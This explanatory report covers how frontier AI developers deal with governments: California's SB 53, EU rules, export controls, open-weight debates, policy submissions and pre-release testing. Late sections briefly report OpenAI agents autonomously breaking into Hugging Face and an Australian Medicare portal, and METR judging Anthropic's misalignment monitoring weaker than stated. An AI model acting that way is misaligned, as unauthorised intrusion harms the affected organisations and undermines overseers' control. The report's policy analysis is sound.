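# How frontier AI developers deal with governments: capability leadership, safety advocacy and influence on policy

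## Who are the frontier developers, and which parts of government do they deal with?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (called xAI until July 2026). They compete to stay ahead of one another and of Chinese developers. They also warn officials about what their models could do, ask for some laws, oppose others and sell their products to government. Officials test and buy the models, restrict who may use them and write the rules.

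The political climate has changed a good deal since 2023. That year, OpenAI openly asked for licensing of powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Under President Trump's second administration, the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate those models at all.

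### The companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholder returns. It opened its share offering to investors on November 10 (Anthropic, 2026), and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq nine days later. The company raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing matters for policy because a company that sells shares to the public must tell investors what could hurt it, and governments are among the main risks for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* called the company's court fight with the Pentagon the most prominent risk it would have to disclose. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) pointed to the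 government's power to shut the company down.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought it was an "ill-advised moment to go public." By December 1 the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and seeking up to $20 billion from private investors in the meantime, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) notes that both figures were lower than in September because investors were less interested than the company expected. OpenAI and Anthropic both need investors to believe that no legislature or agency will close off their market, which gives them a reason besides safety to care about policy.

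Google and Microsoft are older than OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (2021), and depend far less on selling AI models. Both sell cloud computing to government agencies, and both had lobbyists in Washington years before the younger companies were founded. Each has also invested in a rival, Microsoft in OpenAI and Google in Anthropic, so a rule that hurts the younger companies can cost the older ones money too.

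Meta stands out for having built its AI strategy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer publishes their weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training. It changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a closed model. It partly changed back in October, when *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that Meta was releasing the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters. Developers cannot recall weights once other people have copies. A law that holds developers responsible for altered copies, or requires them to be able to shut those copies down, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have, therefore burdens companies that publish weights the most.

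SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026 and finished absorbing it in July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). SpaceX had sold shares to the public the month before. The news site Semafor reported from its prospectus that the US government accounts for a fifth of the business and that Musk controls 85 percent of the vote. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium- and heavy-lift missions in the US national security launch program, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon could stop using the company's Grok models immediately but could hardly do without its rockets, which gives SpaceX a kind of leverage over a customer that no other developer on the list quite has.

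### The terms the laws use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has good examples of the legal vocabulary. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to identify them, preferably before the models are finished. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Any developer above that threshold must make some basic public disclosures. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer"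 and has considerably more obligations.

The European Union's AI Act sets its upper threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. According to Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS, three models were above California's threshold in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen were between the two. By those estimates, SB 53 would apply only to OpenAI and xAI. These are outside estimates, though, and the true count is probably higher because developers seldom publish their own figures. Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. The California legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

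A catastrophic risk, in SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
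- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not count a fall in share prices as damage. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. These last two provisions leave much military and intelligence work outside the law. Europe's definition of a serious incident is far wider and includes the death of one person, violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment.

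A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests for severe risks and decides whether to develop or release a model. The major developers wrote these documents voluntarily before any state required them. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. Because each company still chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, the law mainly enforces the company's own commitments rather than a common standard.

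An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk claims. California asks large developers to disclose how much they used one. Illinois's SB 315, which had been approved by June 2026, requires them to use one. CSIS found that earlier versions of the California and New York bills included the same requirement, but legislators removed it.

### The government bodies

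State legislatures can impose duties on any developer that does business in the state, subject to the governor's veto. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That is very little money to a company that has just raised $81.3 billion, so a public lawsuit over a false statement about risk would probably do more damage than the fine. Developers that want laws passed also turn to the states. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* that the company was promoting its economic policies in the states because they had a better chance there.

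Congress could override much of this by preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, but it has not done so. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it, and in April 2026 Axios wrote that efforts at preemption had repeatedly failed. SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it. Even without such a law, the state may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting in place of its own.

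The White House acts mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies but are not statutes. President Biden's 2023 order introduced the compute threshold that most state bills still use. President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government their models before release. A president can also tell agencies what not to buy. Trump directed every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

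The Commerce Department has two different roles. It administers most export controls, which can bar foreigners from American technology. On June 12, 2026, the federal government used an export-control directive to block people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first of these in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. CAISI can't veto a release under a voluntary agreement, so its influence depends on what it finds and whom it tells.

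The Pentagon buys models and negotiates with developers over how it may use them. It can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, which can shut the supplier out of defense work. The Next Web describes the label as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic after the company refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models.

In Brussels, the European Commission's AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of models above the 10^25 line must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems from attack. The AI Office can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, which triggers the same duties. California's drafters considered giving their attorney general a weaker version of that power but abandoned the idea. A voluntary Code of Practice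 sets out in detail how companies can meet the European duties.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a testing body like CAISI. Anthropic's statement of policy positions, *Policy*, reports that the company submits its systems to both bodies before release.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Episode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110; Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit | CSIS |
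| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | CSIS |
| June 2024 | The European Union enacts the AI Act | CSIS |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to US government testing | MeriTalk |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | CSIS |
| Mid-2025 | Congress drops the moratorium on state AI laws | CSIS |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Goodwin |
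| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act; Trump issues his order against state AI laws | CSIS |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of its Mythos model | CSIS |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with CAISI | NIST |
| June 2026 | Trump's order on voluntary pre-release access; the export directive on Mythos and Fable | CSIS |
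| June 2026 | SpaceX sells shares to the public | CBS News |
| November 2026 | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq | CBS News |
| December 2026 | OpenAI's planned listing moves to the first half of 2027 | EconoTimes |

### Three aims that can conflict

A developer in this position wants to stay ahead, reduce the technology's risks, and keep officials willing to listen. Anthropic is open about all three aims. In its policy statement, it backs measures that help democracies keep a lead in advanced AI, argues that industry alone should not govern such a fast-moving technology, and points to the use of Claude in all three branches of the US government. It also describes itself there as the builder of the world's most capable AI systems. Capability leadership can mean either a country's lead or a company's, and the two are easy to confuse. If one American company overtakes another, the United States still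 keeps its lead.

A developer that holds a model back for more testing gives its rivals time to catch up, unless the law makes them wait too. Caution can also damage a company's standing with officials, as it did when Anthropic refused to lift its limits on military use. Building a highly capable model can create trouble with the government as well. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and according to CSIS, that ability led an administration committed to deregulation to briefly consider a government review of models before release. The export directive came about two months after the model's restricted release.

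At other times one act serves every aim. A company that gives CAISI access to an unreleased model may learn of a flaw, earn some goodwill and ship a better product, and an outsider cannot tell which of these it wanted most. Axios suggested, less charitably, that executives can make their grander proposals knowing they probably won't be adopted and "still claim they warned Washington." That may be fair to some of their proposals to Congress, but it fits the state laws less well, since Anthropic advocated for SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and all three passed.

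## Why do companies that want to lead in AI also ask for rules?

Developers give two main reasons why it matters who has the best models. The first is that a company worried about the safety of powerful AI has to build it to study it, and then wants rules so that less careful rivals can't profit from its caution. The second is that if American developers fall behind China, an authoritarian state will shape the technology instead. The safety argument leads fairly directly to regulation, but companies have used the China argument to ask for many things, including less regulation.

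### The safety case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the case at length. Its premises are roughly these:

1. AI will probably keep improving fast, and may match people at most intellectual work within a decade.
2. Nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.
3. The way to find out is mostly by experiment, because theory alone tends to miss real problems and dwell on imaginary ones.
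4. The experiments need the largest models.

Anthropic concludes that some institution must both work with large models and put safety first, and says this is a major reason the company exists.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, for which the essay gives four reasons. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. For example, in Constitutional AI a model criticizes and revises its own answers against written principles, and a weak model may do this too badly for the method to be useful. Researchers also need to see how methods and risks change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will likely require work on large models.

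The essay also assumes, mostly without saying so, that other companies would build these models at about the same speed if Anthropic did not. If that is false, staying out might be safer. The fourth premise is weaker than it was in 2023, since anyone with enough hardware can now download a large open-weight model, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, and experiment on it. Frontier developers still have early access to the most capable systems. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic must do to succeed at safety, makes that access central to its plan and lists too little computing power and a botched training run among the threats to safety work.

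Being at the frontier may also help a company set norms, as the leading developers did with the safety frameworks that California later made compulsory. Google's paper *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* similarly proposes a standards body for frontier AI that would build on the frameworks of Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Anthropic treats this kind of work as part of safety, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists policy advocacy alongside security, safeguards and alignment as an area where the company must quickly improve.

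Officials are also more likely to listen to a company with evidence of its own. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. The company then asked the government to build up its capacity to test such models. A university could have made the same request, but without results from testing the model before release.

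### Does this speed up the race?

The obvious objection is that a safety-minded company at the frontier still adds to the competition. When it releases a better model, rivals hurry to match it, investors put in more money, and everyone has less time for testing. *Core views* itself warns that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, and it acknowledges a "difficult trade-off" between learning from frontier models and accelerating their development.

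How bad the trade is depends on how hard safety turns out to be. In the essay, Anthropic describes three broad possibilities. If safety is easy, its research matters less, because other developers would probably avoid disaster anyway. If safety is hard but solvable, work on frontier models could prevent disaster. If it is close to impossible, nobody should build very advanced systems, and Anthropic sees its job as proving this and warning others. Anthropic concedes that the impossible case might look like the easy one until very powerful systems exist. So a company could keep building in good faith and learn too late that safety was close to impossible.

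Anthropic replied in 2023 partly by pointing to its own restraint. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It also planned to promise that it would build models beyond certain capability thresholds only if they met safety standards, and to let an outside organization check this. Anthropic also argued that too much caution has a drawback, because the most careful researchers would then study only systems far behind the frontier.

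That is a decent argument for staying near the frontier, but it doesn't show that the company must lead. By March 2025, Anthropic was telling the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was, by many benchmarks, the most capable AI system on the market. It still shows some restraint, since it restricted the release of Mythos a year later. But the original defense, that Claude would not push the public state of the art, no longer fits because Anthropic now advertises its lead.

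Rules are supposed to do what one developer's restraint can't, because a law also slows its rivals. A company can therefore try to lead in AI and ask for limits on AI development without contradicting itself. For example, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, asks for government authority to block dangerous deployments.

### The China argument

At the national level, the claim is that the United States must lead in AI because otherwise China will. OpenAI (2025) made this claim in its submission to the White House, describing a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." Its main evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. OpenAI thought R1 was at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

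Four kinds of request followed from this, and the argument supports some of them better than others.

**Chip export controls.** These controls are directly connected to leading in AI. Training needs advanced chips, American companies design the best ones, and denying them to China should slow its developers. But the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that "reactive" controls hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress," according to the comparison of submissions by the policy site Just Security.

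**Power and data centers.** Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by then. It warned that developers who couldn't get power at home might move to authoritarian countries that offered it cheaply. OpenAI noted that transmission lines can take ten years or more to build, and asked for a National Transmission Highway Act modeled on the interstate highways, along with special zones with faster permits. Microsoft asked for a modernized grid and permits for data centers, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. These measures would help the companies whether or not China was catching up, but electricity shortages do limit how much computing they can install.

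OpenAI argued that American developers need a fair use right to train on copyrighted work. Chinese developers would train on it regardless of the law, it reasoned, so American developers without that right would have less data and worse models. In that case, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." This argument leaves out licensing. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that more than 400 Hollywood figures told the administration that AI companies could negotiate licenses like any other industry. The column also called it absurd to suggest that paying for data would immediately lose the race. Licensing would certainly cost developers money, but that is a much weaker claim than OpenAI's.

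OpenAI has asked for lighter rules. It counted 781 state AI bills and argued that they would help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted Congress to shield developers from state laws on frontier model security if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. Its example of such a law was California's SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. Two years earlier, OpenAI had asked for licensing. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, also mentioned the request about state bills in the headline.

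### What four companies asked for in 2025

After President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into an AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sent submissions in March 2025. Google (2025) warned, as OpenAI did, that the American lead was "not assured." Meta wrote that open models were essential to winning the race against China.

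| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Keep strict controls on China, but put more countries in the least restricted tier and drop national caps on computing power | Tighten controls on chips and restrict exports of some model weights | "Balanced" controls that burden American cloud providers less | No controls on open models |
| State laws | Preempt laws on frontier model security for developers that join a voluntary federal partnership | No request | Preempt laws affecting frontier models | Warns that differing state rules raise costs |
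| Copyright | Preserve fair use for training | No request | Preserve fair use and exceptions for text and data mining | An executive order declaring training on public data fair use |
| AI in government | Faster security approval and custom models for classified work | AI for every task in which federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Faster approval, several vendors and systems that work together | Open models wherever possible |

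The export row refers to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy.

The companies also disagreed about testing. Anthropic wanted to preserve the government's AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and said that if evidence showed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. OpenAI preferred a "purely voluntary" partnership and suggested that a redesigned institute might run it. Google also supported voluntary evaluations and wanted other countries to accept tests done in a developer's home country. It opposed disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets and asked that developers not be liable when customers misuse their models.

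Many of these positions follow from what each company sells. Google runs a global cloud business, and it objected to a chip rule that burdened cloud providers. If officials acted on its complaint about insecure "legacy vendors" in government, contracts that older suppliers hold would open up. Meta gave its models away and asked the government to use free models. Meta (2024), a comment to a Commerce Department agency, had already argued that openness leads to safer products, faster innovation and a larger market. Meta therefore held this position before it cited the Chinese rival as a reason for it, and Platformer made the same criticism of OpenAI.

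Anthropic's submission fits this pattern less well. The company did not ask for relief from copyright or state law, and it raised the possibility of compulsory tests for itself. A company that already runs such tests gives up little by accepting a requirement, but Google and OpenAI also had testing programs and did not offer to accept one.

None of the four discussed safety at length under that name. Platformer found the word "safety" once in Google's submission and never in Meta's, and compared Anthropic's use of national security language to "hiding a pill inside a spoonful of peanut butter." (The column discloses that its author's partner works at Anthropic.) A commenter on the forum LessWrong wished Anthropic's submission had admitted that AI could cause disaster by accident, without a malicious user, and that preventing this might mean changing what companies build. *Core views* had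 put that problem first among its risks, but the submission came closest to it in a request for a study of how to keep control over "highly agentic models."

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the plan's contents as including fewer regulations, federal funding that takes account of a state's AI climate, support for open-source AI, model evaluations and national security assessments. Most of the companies could find something in it to support. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. In October OpenAI praised the plan for recognizing that the American lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. It's hard to know how much any submission influenced the plan, because the administration had already said publicly that it wanted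 faster AI and fewer burdens.

### Chips: Anthropic against Nvidia

Chip export policy divides the companies that otherwise agree about China. Nvidia sells chips and wants to sell more abroad. Anthropic sells access to models, so a ban on chip exports to China doesn't reduce its sales but does hurt some of its competitors.

In 2025 Anthropic called it a loophole that export controls did not cover the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but excels at generating text. This matters because developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well. Many countries could also order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit because smugglers might use such orders.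 It also proposed requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. OpenAI partly agreed, suggesting that controls on China could extend to chips for reinforcement learning and large-scale use of models.

The dispute moved to Congress in 2026. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was again urging tighter controls, this time arguing that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Members of Congress were then moving to put three export measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow,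 2026). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften them. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) also reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted President Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have no part in the negotiations.

Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic quit the Information Technology Industry Council, a major Washington trade association, in September over a disagreement about chips. Anthropic gave up a useful ally on taxes, procurement and the other issues such groups work on, though leaving doesn't prove that its belief is sincere.

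By November, anger at Nvidia was growing in both parties, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Scissors and Wong (2026), of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit." On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the three measures to the defense bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Washington was still allowing sales of the previous generation, the H200, case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.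 The measures were not yet law. Anthropic had been asking for something like them since at least early 2025, but Congress may have needed little persuading because it was so angry at Nvidia.

### Open-weight models

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but in July 2026 they were giving policymakers similar warnings about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that once developers release a model's weights, they can no longer withdraw access, update the safeguards or stop misuse. Anthropic had already raised concerns in its 2025 submission, which reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was clear.

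The headline overstates how far OpenAI went. The company has an open model of its own and in 2025 called the choice between open and closed models a false one. In July 2026 its spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness," and that they showed the need for a national framework. OpenAI didn't explain how that framework would treat open models, but it did warn against distillation. American officials were already moving against it, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft.

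Both companies would gain if officials restricted open models, because a free model that is nearly as good takes customers from a paid one. Critics, including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said the scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Supporters of open models also fear that treating distillation as theft could end up restricting independently built models.

Defenders of open models see the loss of central control as an advantage, since no company can decide who uses a model or how. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research," because researchers can modify and study open models more freely. *AI Policy @🤗* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes them as typically more transparent and adaptable. The Action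 Plan says, in a passage reprinted by Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, that many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they can't send to a closed model's vendor.

Opponents of restrictions on open models also cite China. They argue that if American developers stop publishing strong models, the world will build on Chinese ones. Meta told the White House that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard and spread "authoritarian values." Stanford HAI (2025) called open innovation a strategic advantage for the United States. The administration largely accepted this argument, and its AI plan credited American open models with "geostrategic value," according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). Platformer countered that researchers had used Meta's Llama model to build applications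 for the Chinese military.

Amodei is right that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model, but as the defenders point out, most open models so far have been very useful to people who could not have built their own. Both sides could accept a rule that restricted only models whose tests showed severe risks. They would need to agree on a test, and Axios noted that the United States had no detailed safety standards even for its own models.

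### The calls for regulation in September 2026

By September 2026, chief executives Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were publicly asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report. Altman was returning to something like OpenAI's 2023 position.

President Trump led the opposition, and on September 14 he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy." Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. The companies themselves had supplied some of the arguments for this position. Eighteen months earlier, Google had told the same administration that AI policy had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks," and OpenAI had told it that state rules would help China. Anthropic had also promised "American dominance," though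 it had not asked for lighter rules.

Democrats wanted to do more. House members met privately to discuss AI, Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for his colleagues, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia campaigned for sweeping action. The split was not entirely along party lines. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, were both due to speak at an AI conference in Washington, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an investigation into OpenAI after its system autonomously hacked another AI company.

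Members of both parties agreed that AI needed more safeguards, but few expected Congress to act soon. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group had recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but there was little follow-up. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing election security and the budget among the things Congress had failed to finish.

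## How do developers inform governments about what their models can do?

Most of what officials know about a new AI model comes from the company that built it. Government bodies can test some models themselves before release, but only if the developer provides access.

| Channel | Who receives it | What they learn | Who chooses the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Legislators and the public | The company's general view of benefits and risks | The company, subject to questions |
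| Written comments | The agency that asked, and usually the public | Policy requests, sometimes with test results | The company |
| System cards and risk reports | Anyone | Test results and the company's case that the risk is acceptable | The company, within state disclosure laws |
| Incident reports | State officials | What went wrong | The law, once the company decides that the incident qualifies |
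| Testing before release | CAISI, UK AISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Results that government staff obtained themselves | The testers, within the access the company gives |
| Private briefings | Selected officials | What one model can do, sometimes with a demonstration | The company |

### Testimony

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies all six, covering 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped them into themes. This method, thematic analysis, identifies recurring ideas but doesn't measure how common they are or show who persuaded whom.

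Leach found that senators took up three ideas from executives: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. The senators often dropped the executives' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped to build tools that would one day help cure cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, counted curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses." Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in development because he didn't think it would happen. Leach argues that the belief that AI can't be stopped kept senators from considering laws that would slow it.

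The evidence of industry influence is weaker than Leach suggests. The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen, but its own appendix lists 21 people and classes eight as purely industry. Only three of those eight spoke for frontier developers: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call for a pause. Senators may also have held these ideas before anyone testified. The quotations do show that witnesses said much about what AI might do someday but little about what any particular model could do at the time.

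### Written comments, system cards and risk reports

Written comments can be more specific. Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House, for instance, included test results on biological weapons. But companies write comments in response to an agency's questions, and they usually want something, so they tend to present evidence alongside a request.

Developers describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests in a system card, or model card, which they publish with the model. Officials normally get the card on the day of release, when everyone else does, which is too late to influence the decision to release the model. The cards vary in quality, as do the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes xAI's framework as "barebones" and sees no realistic way for the state to demand more under that law.

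Companies also write broader risk reports, in which they make a case about how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe. The independent evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting with access to material that the public can't see, and its reviews give some idea of what companies leave out.

In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals nobody intended). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Based on examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

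In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a legislator who had read only that report would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable safety argument, but a company that wanted to protect its trade secrets could say the same. To its credit, Anthropic let METR see the material and publish the criticism.

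OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The value of these audits will depend largely on the auditors' independence. Writing about Illinois's audit law, Bullock warned that auditors paid by the companies they audit will compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

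### Incident reports

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents promptly. Bullock summarizes these as the theft of a model's weights or alarming model behavior that suggests a catastrophic risk. The developer first has to notice the incident and decide that it qualifies, and outsiders will seldom be able to check that decision. The reports go to a state office, although the federal government has most of the relevant expertise. A draft federal bill would send them to federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

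Companies also publish their own accounts, sometimes well after the event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI acknowledged in a late August report that it could have acted sooner to prevent the breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

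### Testing before release

Testing starts with a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two American agreements in 2024, promising the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their major new models before and after release. UK AISI also relies on developers' cooperation.

The developer then gives the testers access, ideally more than a customer would get. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters may block others. Testers need to know what the model could do without these safeguards, since someone might break them or steal the weights. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had given both institutes several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked.

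Government testers measure a model's dangerous abilities and try to defeat its safeguards. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested its skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and then tried to make it answer requests it should refuse. The testers had limited time, so a poor score could mean either that the model lacked an ability or that they hadn't found the right way to bring it out.

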